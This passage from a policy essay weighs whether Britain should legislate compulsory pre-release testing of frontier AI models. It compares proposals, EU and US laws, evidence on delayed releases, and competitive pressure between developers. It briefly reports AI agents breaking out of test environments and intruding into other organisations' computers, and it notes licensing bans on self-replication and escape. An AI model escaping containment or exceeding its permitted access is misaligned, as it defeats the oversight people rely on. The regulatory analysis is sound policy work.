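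The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggested a slower route, in which ministers could hold interim powers until a later bill created the frontier regulator that Britain might eventually need. Interim powers would be quick to set up, but ministers would be making decisions directly about foreign companies whose investment they also want.

Ministers have not taken a consistent position on the committee's findings. Byrne wrote on 30 November that Andy Burnham had taken up many of the report's principles. Less than a week later, Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing, which would have filled at least one of the ten gaps. By convention, the government replies to the committee within two months of publication, so its response is due by the middle of January 2027.

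### Other proposals for a British law

Burnham's government could choose from several other designs, which differ most in how many companies they cover.

| Proposal | Who it covers | Main duty | Enforcer | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onwurah's sales bar | Companies that sell frontier models in Britain | Let AISI test the model first | AISI would test, but an Act would have to say who enforces | No British sales |
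| OpenAI's call for rules | The few companies at the frontier | In its American blueprint, evaluations, audits and transparency reports | In the blueprint, partly government buyers | In the blueprint, no access to government contracts |
| Lord Holmes's bill | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | Appoint an AI officer, disclose training data, admit auditors | A new AI Authority, working with existing regulators | Whatever offences and fines ministers create |
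| Ada Lovelace Institute | AI developers | Give access for testing and meet release conditions | A dedicated regulator | Intervention by the regulator |
| ControlAI's licensing plan | Developers above set levels of computing power | Hold a licence and avoid banned capabilities | A new regulator | No permission to develop or deploy |

Onwurah's proposal is the simplest. It would bar companies from selling a model in Britain if they had skipped testing by AISI. Compliance would be easy to check, and the ban would close the gap that Anthropic exposed in September. But a company could let AISI test a model, ignore the findings and still sell it, so the ban would have to come with a power to act on bad results.

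The word "sell" is also too narrow, because many chatbots are free and so are open-weight models. The law would have to cover any model that a company makes available. It would also need a threshold, or every start-up that adjusted an existing model would have to wait for AISI to test it. AISI would need a deadline for testing, because otherwise a backlog could keep a product off the market.

OpenAI called in September 2026 for binding rules limited to the few companies at the frontier. It has some interest in such rules, since it already does much of what they would probably require, and national rules might protect it from differing local ones. But the narrow scope matches Labour's 2024 manifesto and would spare small firms the cost of compliance. OpenAI's blueprint for American law included a procurement gate, which makes certain safety requirements a condition of selling to government.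 British ministers could probably set a similar condition for their own contracts without a frontier AI Act, but a company that did not want government work could ignore it.

Anthropic's chief executive has also published principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. Two of the leading developers are at least open to some binding rules, so British ministers cannot easily argue that the whole industry would oppose a law, though the companies might still object to one specific to Britain.

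Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, wrote the only one of these proposals to pass either House. He introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He introduced it again in March 2025, and it lapsed when the session ended in spring 2026. Parallel Parliament (2026) records that on 4 June he opened a short debate and asked ministers how they assessed the case for a cross-sector AI bill.

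Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would create an AI Authority to look for gaps in what existing regulators cover and to accredit independent auditors. Businesses that use AI would need a responsible officer, and anyone training a model would have to give the authority a record of the third-party data and intellectual property they used. The bill sets no computing-power threshold and does not require frontier models to be tested before release, so it would do more to help job applicants unfairly rejected by a recruitment tool than to support AISI's work.

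It also relies on secondary legislation more than any other proposal here. Ministers would have to make regulations before businesses owed most of the duties, and regulations would also create the offences and fines. If ministers were reluctant to make them, the UK could have an AI Act and an AI Authority for years with hardly any obligations on businesses.

Ritchie proposes that a single regulator enforce what companies have already promised. He argues that this could reduce the total burden of regulation, because one regulator would deal with a flaw in the underlying model that many regulators would otherwise have to deal with separately. The approach also has a political advantage, since companies would find it hard to call their own promises unreasonable. But Parliament would have to remove many of the qualifications in the Seoul commitments, such as "as appropriate", and the law would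 then no longer match what the companies had agreed to.

ControlAI has the strictest plan. Its regulator would license frontier developers in three tiers, with checks before, during and after development, and would prohibit capabilities such as unauthorised replication, breaking out of a test environment and autonomous self-improvement. These rules would cover internal use, which most other proposals barely address.

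A British regulator could apply such licences fully only to development in Britain, and the main frontier laboratories train elsewhere. It could keep an unlicensed foreign model off the British market, but only after the training that ControlAI considers dangerous had happened. The ban on breaking out of a test environment also needs careful wording. Agents from more than one leading company broke out in 2026, so a rule against any model that had ever done so could exclude many frontier models. ControlAI might welcome that result, but Parliament should be aware of it before voting for such a rule.

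### What the EU, California and New York already require

The same companies already face frontier rules in their largest Western markets.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Large developers, on thresholds close to California's |
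| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | Much the same, with quicker incident reports |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
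| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, and powers to enforce them since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in 2027 |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, and 10^26 is ten times as many as 10^25. Legislators like this measure because a company knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually stops identifying the most dangerous models. The European Commission can add a model that falls below its threshold. California's revenue test can miss a young laboratory that builds a powerful open-weight model without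 earning much from it. A British Act would probably do better to combine computing power with measured capabilities, as ministers suggested in 2024, and let regulations update both.

The EU has the strongest powers of the three. The Commission can demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. It can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Unlike a licensing system, the Act lets companies release models without waiting for approval.

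Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice, which covers outside testing in more detail. A signatory must have independent evaluators examine any model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way.

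European enforcement is at an early stage. The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident is an important test of the badly fitting definition of a serious incident. Faegre Drinker noted that the first major amendment to the Act came into force in summer 2026. The Commission proposed it mainly to delay and simplify the rules for high-risk uses of AI, which are separate from the duties on the largest models.

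California's law is closer to what Kyle first suggested in 2024, that companies should release their safety data. Its most useful feature is that a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and can be fined if it doesn't, although the developer still writes the framework itself. Its report on a new model must say how far outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to involve any. Legislators dropped a proposed requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Whistleblower protection mainly covers employees who work on the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have less protection.

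In an early dispute over a framework's wording, the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply to that model and that the wording was ambiguous. Under the law, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, so the Midas Project could only complain. A $1 million fine is tiny relative to OpenAI's revenue, but a public finding that it had broken a safety law would probably hurt it more.

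*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choices California makes in carrying out its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has already followed California. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing changes that removed this ban and brought the Act close to California's law. A federal law could still override both state laws.

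None of these three laws would give AISI access to a model. A British law could include powers of access like Europe's, or it could follow California's and provide only for better information.

### An example: a company that declines British testing

Suppose an American developer has finished a model that exceeds every threshold in the table above. A week before launch, it tells AISI that it will not provide access because the US government wants its own agencies to get access first. It then releases the model worldwide, and British customers can use it through the developer's website or a large cloud provider.

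**Under Onwurah's sales bar**, the company breaks the law as soon as it offers the model to British customers, whatever its reason for refusing AISI access. The enforcer tells it to stop, and the company can either suspend its British service or give AISI the model and start selling after the tests. The bar no longer applies once AISI has tested the model, so the company can sell it even if AISI finds a serious flaw. The enforcer also has to deal with the cloud provider and with British software firms that have built the model into their products. Unless the Act covers resale, customers could still reach the model through another company's website after the developer suspends its own service.

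**Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's design**, the company can break the law before launch by refusing a formal demand for access. The regulator could then accept the American agencies' results for now and allow the launch on condition that AISI gets the model within a month, restrict the model to vetted customers, or try to stop the release. This discretion is more sensible than an automatic ban if the American tests were good. But it also gives the company and both governments room to negotiate, and a regulator under enough pressure might accept conditions that achieve little. The company would probably be able to appeal, so the Act would have to specify whether it could keep selling the model while a tribunal considered the case.

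**Under a British copy of California's law**, the refusal would be a breach only if the company's framework had promised AISI access, and its lawyers would take care to leave such a promise out. The company would have to publish the framework and a report on the new model, in which it could truthfully write that American agencies had tested the model and AISI had not. Customers and MPs would then learn this from the company on launch day, rather than from the Financial Times, as they did in September 2026.

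In all three cases, regulations would probably decide whether the model counted as frontier, what kind of access satisfied the law and how large a fine could be. If the Act passed but ministers had not yet made those regulations, the company could decline testing and still launch the model, as Anthropic did.

If the company publishes the model's weights, suspending its British service would no longer matter much, because anyone could download the model from a foreign website and run it privately. The regulator could fine the company and order British hosts to remove their copies, but nobody could recall the model, whatever AISI's tests found.

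## Would a British law cost Britain access to the leading models?

A developer that dislikes a British law can withhold its newest model from British customers. This was Jonathan Reynolds's main argument when he rejected compulsory testing on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that the risk of a legal step was that Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*).

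His case rests on four premises:

1. Britain depends on models that companies build abroad.
2. Developers would delay or withhold those models if British law made testing compulsory.
3. Losing them would hurt British security and growth by more than the law would help.
4. No country can regulate frontier AI alone.

According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

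Reynolds was answering calls for two laws, one to slow AI development and one to require independent tests before release. On the same programme Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said companies should pause training. Much of what Reynolds said, especially about the race between the United States and China, is a good answer to Tallinn but a weaker one to people who only want AISI to examine a model before release.

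### How far Britain depends on foreign models

Reynolds said that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). This is largely true. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, describes Britain as a capable but dependent state with no frontier laboratory of its own. That description counts Google DeepMind as American, although the company does much of its research in London.

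Public investment will not end the dependence soon. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its best-known machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, and *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British firms is using Isambard-AI to build a national open-weight model, but nobody in government says it will match the leading models.

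Open-weight models make Britain less dependent on American companies. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 put capable reasoning models outside the control of any American laboratory. In July 2026 Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it. A British company that lost its American supplier could switch to a model like this, though it would need powerful servers to run the largest ones and would usually be some months behind the frontier.

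This supports Reynolds's argument as much as it weakens it. If a law led American companies to withdraw their models from Britain, some British users would switch to Chinese open-weight models, which the law could hardly control. They would still have AI, but AISI might not have had a chance to test it before release.

### What the study of delayed releases found

The best evidence on the second premise is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Its researchers compared 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain and the EU with the American releases, from June 2018 to May 2026. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

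The researchers measured delay relative to the United States, and put models that arrived late and models that never arrived in the same category. Their summary gives no minimum length for a delay, so the percentages don't show how long people waited.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 7% | 11% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 15% | About 26% |
| Delays to the model ranked most capable at the time | None | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus; developers had access at the same time as Americans |
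| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

For Britain, 7% is about 26 releases in eight years. Meta accounts for a disproportionate share, and delays became less common over time.

The researchers found 68 cases across both markets and tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56. Nine others seemed to have a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that did not yet support the local languages. These judgements depend partly on companies' public statements, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator for a delay that also has commercial causes.

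The main legal obstacle was data protection, particularly the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

Smith, in her UnHerd article against the cyber bill's AI clause, cited the 7% as proof that "regulatory friction is already delaying British access". Regulation did delay access, but none of the delay came from a frontier AI law, because Britain had no such law at any point in the eight years. The study suggests that ministers who want fewer delays should start with data protection.

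AI rules cannot explain the difference between 7% and 11% either. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the researchers think the EU did worse because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. This is probably the study's most useful finding for anyone drafting a British testing law, because it suggests that companies hold models back when they cannot tell what the law requires. An Act that left the content of a test to later regulations could therefore delay releases even if no model had failed the test.

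Some press coverage did not distinguish between Britain and the EU. In January, Fortune (2025) blamed "Europe's stringent legal landscape" for the absence of OpenAI's video tool, Sora, from both markets. Sora launched in both at the end of February, less than three months after its American launch.

The study supports the view that legal risk sometimes makes companies delay releasing a model in Britain, and a new law could add to that risk. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said that policymakers should treat delays as one factor in designing AI rules, according to EU Tech Loop's *Study: data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe*. But nothing in the figures suggests that companies would abandon the British market. The study also could not measure the effect of compulsory testing, because neither Britain nor the EU had it.

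### When companies withdraw a product

A few cases outside the study show what companies do when one country makes a demand they dislike. At the end of March 2023 the data protection authority in Italy, which has a smaller economy than Britain, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, changed its privacy information and age checks, and restored access four weeks later.

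Other withdrawals have lasted longer, though the companies kept selling almost everything else. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023 to avoid a law that would have made it pay publishers. It thought news was worth less than the law would cost. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for stored files, after the Home Office had reportedly demanded a way to read them. Apple feared that complying would weaken a product it sells worldwide.

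OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already voluntarily let AISI test their models. A legal duty to do so would mostly formalise current practice, as long as the tests had a deadline and the testers protected the companies' secrets. A company would have more reason to withhold a model from Britain if the tests could drag on, if it had to hand over the weights, or if its own government told it not to cooperate.

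That last possibility is the most serious. In September the White House asked companies not to share new models with AISI first. If Britain had banned the sale of untested models, the companies would have had to either defy the White House or withhold the models from British customers. They would probably have made the customers wait, perhaps for a few weeks, which is how long the request lasted. British customers would have lost nothing in the case of Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was supplying it only to American organisations.

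Parliament could avoid such a wait by letting the regulator accept American test results for the time being, with AISI's own tests to follow.

### What losing access would cost

Reynolds's argument is most persuasive on cyber defence. Business Quarter reported his view that Britain could lose the technology it needs to deal with the risks of advanced AI. According to Constantin, AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. If Britain banned the sale of such tools, a hospital's security team that obeyed the law would have to use an older model to defend against criminals who had obtained a banned one.

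According to the transcript Byrne published, Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase in reports may partly reflect better detection, but a month's delay could still matter to the people who protect essential services.

This is a reason for the law to exempt vetted defenders. A developer could give a new model to the National Cyber Security Centre and selected companies while AISI was still testing it, as Anthropic did when it released its Mythos models to approved partners before anyone else. With that exemption, a short delay would do little harm to security.

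The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, seems to see no conflict between testing and security. The day before Reynolds spoke, Metreweli called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She may have meant an international norm rather than a British statute, but she is unlikely to have recommended the practice if she expected it to leave British defenders without good tools.

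Mills (2026) reported in *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models* that Reynolds had warned that a law to slow AI development would damage the economy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year.

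But those estimates are for AI across the whole economy. If one model arrives six weeks late, British firms lose only six weeks of its advantage over the model they already have. Most would not notice, although some software companies might. British organisations often get AI through cloud services and software subscriptions, so a delay to one model could hold up updates to many products built on it.

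A complete withdrawal by the American developers would be far worse, and Reynolds would be right to avoid it if it were at all likely. The available evidence suggests they are unlikely to withdraw in response to testing alone.

### What Britain can regulate alone

Reynolds said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. He is right that Parliament cannot stop a company in California from training a dangerous model, and a British pause would not slow the race between American and Chinese developers.

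Constantin reported Liam Byrne's reply that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Countries routinely do this with other imports. Most new cars in Britain are built abroad, and each model has to meet British safety requirements before people can drive it on British roads. A testing rule for AI models on the British market would work the same way, and its purpose would be to protect people in Britain, whatever happened in the global AI race.

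Byrne's answer addresses only part of the danger that worries Burnham, because a rule about sales does not apply to internal use abroad or to open weights that people have already downloaded.

His reply is strongest for companies that already obey binding rules elsewhere, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies have not closed their European services or left California.

However, companies that stay in a market do not always comply fully. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* looked at the summaries of training data that the EU requires developers to publish and found twenty missing. Most developers that had published summaries named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as a source but did not say which version they had used, so outsiders could not tell which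 pages were in the training data. A British regulator should expect similar gaps in its first years.

The comparison with the EU also has limits. Compulsory pre-release testing would go further than European law does, and the EU has about 450 million people to Britain's 69 million. Companies often adopt EU rules worldwide because running two versions of a product is expensive, a pattern scholars call the Brussels Effect. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes a "London Effect" as less likely and warns that companies might leave Britain if it imposed requirements they do not already meet.

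It advises Britain to stay close to the Seoul commitments and to the EU's rules for the most powerful models. A company that already prepares evaluations and incident reports for the EU could send Britain much the same material, so it would have little reason to leave. A test that only Britain required would be a greater risk, but AISI could reduce the extra work by accepting evidence the company had prepared for other governments.

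American policy may also have made government testing less novel. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, told the Lords on 4 June 2026 that the Trump administration had that week issued an executive order "compelling" developers to submit new frontier models for review. If she described the order correctly, the companies could not easily object to government testing in principle. The White House might still object to testing by a foreign government. It has also opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

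### How much leverage Britain has

Britain is a smaller market than the United States or the EU, but it matters to these companies. When OpenAI signed its memorandum with the government in July 2025, it counted Britain among its top three markets for paying subscribers. A company that withdrew would lose that revenue to any competitor willing to be tested. Britain therefore has more leverage over one developer acting alone than over all of them acting together or following an instruction from Washington.

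Google DeepMind's presence gives Britain a different kind of leverage. The company has laboratories, computers and senior researchers in London, so a British inspector could enter its premises and a court could order it to produce documents. Moving thousands of people would be expensive for Google, and many would refuse to go. But if Parliament regulated development in Britain strictly and foreign models sold in Britain lightly, it would penalise the one frontier developer that does its research in the country. Google could then start new projects in California instead without closing anything in London. A legal duty that applied to every company selling models in Britain would treat them all equally.

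AISI's expertise may be worth more to the developers than either of these. It helps companies find flaws for free. AISI has about £80 million a year for this work, while Metreweli put worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion. Companies that stopped cooperating would lose some useful advice, though they could buy part of it from private testers or get it from American agencies. AISI's work gives developers a reason to cooperate with Britain, but it is unlikely to decide whether they sell there.

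### The fear for AISI's early access

The officials' concern about a new regulator differs from Reynolds's concern about customers. Companies might be more guarded with AISI if a regulator could act on its findings, and the American government might be less willing to let its companies share secrets with a foreign regulator than with a research partner.

The fear that a law would reduce Britain's access is reasonable, because a legal right to test a model is usually narrower than what a willing company will offer. Lawyers would argue over what the Act required, and AISI might get a model on time but lose the informal conversations that help its staff work out where to look for problems. An Act could give AISI a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more, but it could not ensure that they would.

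AISI lost access in September 2026, when Britain had no frontier regulator and no bill to create one. The voluntary arrangement failed even though nothing in it had offended anyone in Washington. A regulator might make another interruption more likely, but ministers cannot claim that access is secure under the current system. A statute would also give them something to negotiate with, so they could do more than ask for access back.

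### The Tech Prosperity Deal and American trade demands

American policy affects both customers' and AISI's access to the models, so a trade dispute may be a greater risk than a company choosing to leave. Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit. It covers cooperation on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Alongside the deal, American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain, most of it from Microsoft.

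The deal is a memorandum of understanding, so neither government can enforce it. On AI, the two governments promise joint research, policies that favour innovation, and closer work between AISI and its American counterpart on how to measure what advanced models can do. The text ties the deal to progress on a wider trade agreement between the two countries.

In December 2025 the United States suspended its deal with Britain. American officials were frustrated with the trade talks, and press reports named Britain's food standards, digital services tax and online safety rules among their complaints. The two governments later revived only part of the deal.

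None of those complaints was about testing AI models, since Britain had no such requirement. But the online safety rules show how a British law that mainly affects American technology companies can come up in talks about food and tariffs. A frontier AI law would at first affect almost only American companies. In August 2025 Trump had also threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with new tariffs and with limits on exports of advanced chips, which Britain needs for the data centres it wants to build.

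Britain has resisted some of this pressure before. When it agreed a tariff deal with Trump in May 2025, it kept its digital services tax, a 2% charge on the British revenue of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces, and the companies that pay it did not leave. Ministers would have to judge how strongly the American government would object to a testing law. A rule that accepted American test results would probably meet less opposition than one that ignored them.

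Britain could lose access to the leading models even if it had no AI rules. When the American government restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June 2026, British users lost access along with everyone else. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation. Reynolds's warning about losing models is therefore sensible, but the most dramatic loss so far was unrelated to any British law.

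### The G20 and a possible convention

Ministers would rather seek an international agreement before any dedicated British legislation, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027, after a summit in Miami in mid-December. Burnham wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, based on the four principles he gave the Liaison Committee. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

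The plans still lack detail. When an MP asked which AI security issues Britain would prioritise, the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore said in a written answer of 27 November that the government would give full details after Miami.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which any effective agreement on frontier models would need. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on safeguards against loss of control, but only with the support of those two countries. The G20 normally works by consensus, and its declarations have no legal force. A Manchester Compact would probably be another set of promises, this time by governments, and each country would still need its own law to bind developers.

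The timing may be favourable. Burnham told MPs that he had spoken to leading AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some in the industry thought intervention was needed. He also borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump, perhaps to make the idea more acceptable to Washington. But if Britain waits for American agreement before legislating, the United States in effect has a veto over British law. It would also be awkward for Burnham to ask other countries to accept independent verification while his Business Secretary rejects it at home.

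Ministers may not all hold the same position. Business Quarter noted that Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections before the talks finish. In August Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to force testing before release if it seemed useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Reynolds's refusal four months later is hard to reconcile with either position.

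The convention that Byrne's committee wants would bind the countries that ratify it, unlike a G20 declaration. But Britain has been slow to ratify the one existing treaty on AI. It signed the Council of Europe's framework convention in September 2024, and in February 2026 a peer was still asking when it would ratify, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). That convention is mainly about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves each country much choice over how to apply it to private companies, so ratifying it would not require anyone to test a frontier model.

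Byrne has also proposed an alliance of countries that could act without waiting for the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) found growing interest in cooperation among middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no frontier industry comparable to America's or China's. If Britain, Canada, Japan and several European countries required the same tests and accepted each other's results, a developer would have to satisfy only one of them, and would lose access to all their markets if it refused. AISI could do much of the testing. The members would first have to agree on what a model must pass, and the American government might respond to the group much as it would to Britain alone.

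## Other arguments for and against legislating now

Even if a testing law never caused Britain to lose access to a model, there would be serious arguments for and against passing one now. Some concern whether companies will keep costly promises while they compete, and how a law would affect investment. Others are that the state might legislate too early or leave too much to ministers, and that the public bears the risk.

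### Competition between developers

A developer that holds back a model for safety tests can lose customers to a rival that does not. Supporters of a law argue that this pressure prevents any company from being careful alone, so companies need a common rule. According to Byrne's transcript, Andy Burnham said some people in the industry had told him that intervention was needed, but he did not say what kind they wanted.

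Suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, have each finished a model and can either release it at once or wait six weeks for outside tests. The profits in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Beta waits | Beta releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Alpha waits** | Alpha 8, Beta 8 | Alpha 2, Beta 10 |
| **Alpha releases at once** | Alpha 10, Beta 2 | Alpha 5, Beta 5 |

If Beta waits, Alpha earns 10 by releasing at once and only 8 by waiting. If Beta releases at once, Alpha earns 5 by doing the same and only 2 by waiting. Alpha therefore does better by releasing at once whatever Beta does, and the same is true of Beta. Both release at once and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 8 each if both had waited.

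Suppose a law fines any company 4 for releasing an untested model. Alpha's profit from an immediate release falls to 6 if Beta waits and to 1 if Beta does not, so Alpha does better by waiting in both cases. Any fine above 3 has this effect, but the law has to cover both companies. If it covers only Alpha, Alpha waits and earns 2 while Beta earns 10, which leaves Alpha worse off than without a law.

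A British law could cover every company that sells in Britain, wherever it is based. But being first in America would still be profitable, so the law would weaken the race between developers less than the example suggests.

Opponents reply that customers, insurers and investors could impose the penalty instead. If they would together cost a careless company more than 3, it would wait even without a law. There is some evidence for this. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, the American evaluator, the same kind of access as its own risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make it withhold certain categories of information. No British law required any of this. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a commercial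 reason to look trustworthy.

Customers react to some risks. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people deliberately limit their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security. But a customer can notice a leak of personal data much more easily than a weakness that would help someone make a biological weapon, and the victims of such a weapon might never have used the model.

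Insurers could in principle charge more to businesses that use poorly tested models. But Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in *Great (public) expectations* (2025) that major insurers were trying to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. A business without such cover has more reason to choose its supplier carefully, but it also has no insurer that might examine the supplier for it.

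Market pressure is therefore likely to work better against ordinary faults than against catastrophes. The companies' frameworks also directly support the competition argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened theirs with reference to what rivals do.

### Immature tests and ministers' powers

Keir Starmer gave the best-known version of the timing argument when he said Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it. In December 2025 his technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she would not bring in a "big all-encompassing bill", according to Parker. She preferred to look for specific areas that needed rules.

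The argument for waiting is strongest on the content of safety tests. Nobody yet knows how to show that a frontier model is safe, so if Parliament wrote today's tests into an Act, companies might have to keep running them after researchers had found better ones. A law drafted in 2023, when most people used AI through chatbots, would probably have concentrated on a model's answers, but the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

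Parliament also legislates slowly. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill took almost twelve months to go from introduction to third reading in the Lords, longer than Anthropic took to release three versions of Mythos.

However, changes in testing methods are a reason to keep detailed tests out of an Act, and many supporters of a law do not want them there. In PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney asked for a statutory footing for AISI and regulatory powers over the most advanced models. A right to examine models would remain useful when testing methods changed. It would also help the government understand AI before writing more detailed rules, as Starmer wanted.

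Parker goes further and argues that the lack of regulation prevents proper testing, because organisations that buy AI cannot "get under the bonnet" of the models. This argument is convincing for a hospital or council, which has little bargaining power over a large developer, but less so for AISI, which has usually obtained access by asking.

One compromise is a narrow Act with regulations that ministers can update. The Act would give AISI access, require companies to report dangerous incidents and specify who enforces those duties. Regulations would set the threshold for a frontier model and the notice period before a release. Ministers could then respond to a new kind of model in months, without a new bill.

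Giving ministers broad powers over frontier AI also raises a constitutional objection. In November 2021 two House of Lords committees warned, in *Democracy Denied?* and *Government by Diktat*, that governments were leaving too much policy to secondary legislation. The Commons last voted down a piece of secondary legislation in 1979. A minister with a broad power over frontier AI could extend a law meant for a dozen companies to thousands of businesses, or set the threshold so high that a favoured investor escaped regulation.

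Parliament can limit these risks in the Act. It could fix the maximum fine, restrict the duties to developers of general-purpose models, and require ministers to publish AISI's advice before they change the threshold. It could also make the powers expire after five years unless both Houses renew them. These limits would slow ministers down a little. The government is poorly placed to raise the objection, since its own clause on AI agents in the cyber bill leaves even the definition of an agent to regulations.

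### Growth, compliance costs and small firms

One argument against a law is that it would slow growth, because companies would spend money on compliance that they could have spent on products, and some would invest in other countries. Nobody has measured how large these effects are for frontier AI. Britain has no such law, and those in California and the EU are too new to have produced good evidence.

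Forecasts of what regulation will cost are a poor substitute for evidence of what it has cost. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, estimated that the EU's proposed AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost a fifth. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped produce the underlying cost figures, replied that the Center had misused them. The figures applied to high-risk systems, and the highest applied only to companies that had none of the required practices in place. Neither calculation covered safety tests for frontier models.

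The evidence on data protection is better. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been intrusive or little used, but the effect was large. However, that law applied to almost every business that handled personal data, including one-person developers, whereas a frontier AI law would apply to perhaps a dozen companies, most of them very rich.

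The argument for exempting smaller firms is that much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. A start-up with ten staff might need to hire a lawyer and an evaluator, while a frontier developer already employs both. TechUK, which represents British technology companies, welcomed the sector-led approach in 2023 and asked ministers to build up regulators' capacity and expertise. A general AI law would burden many businesses that use other companies' models more than a law limited to frontier developers would.

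An exemption based only on revenue could exempt a small laboratory with a very capable model. It would be safer to base the exemption on capability and offer free testing to any small firm above the threshold. Start-ups that build on larger models might have to wait a few weeks for a new model, but they could get better information about its faults than they can now demand from the supplier.

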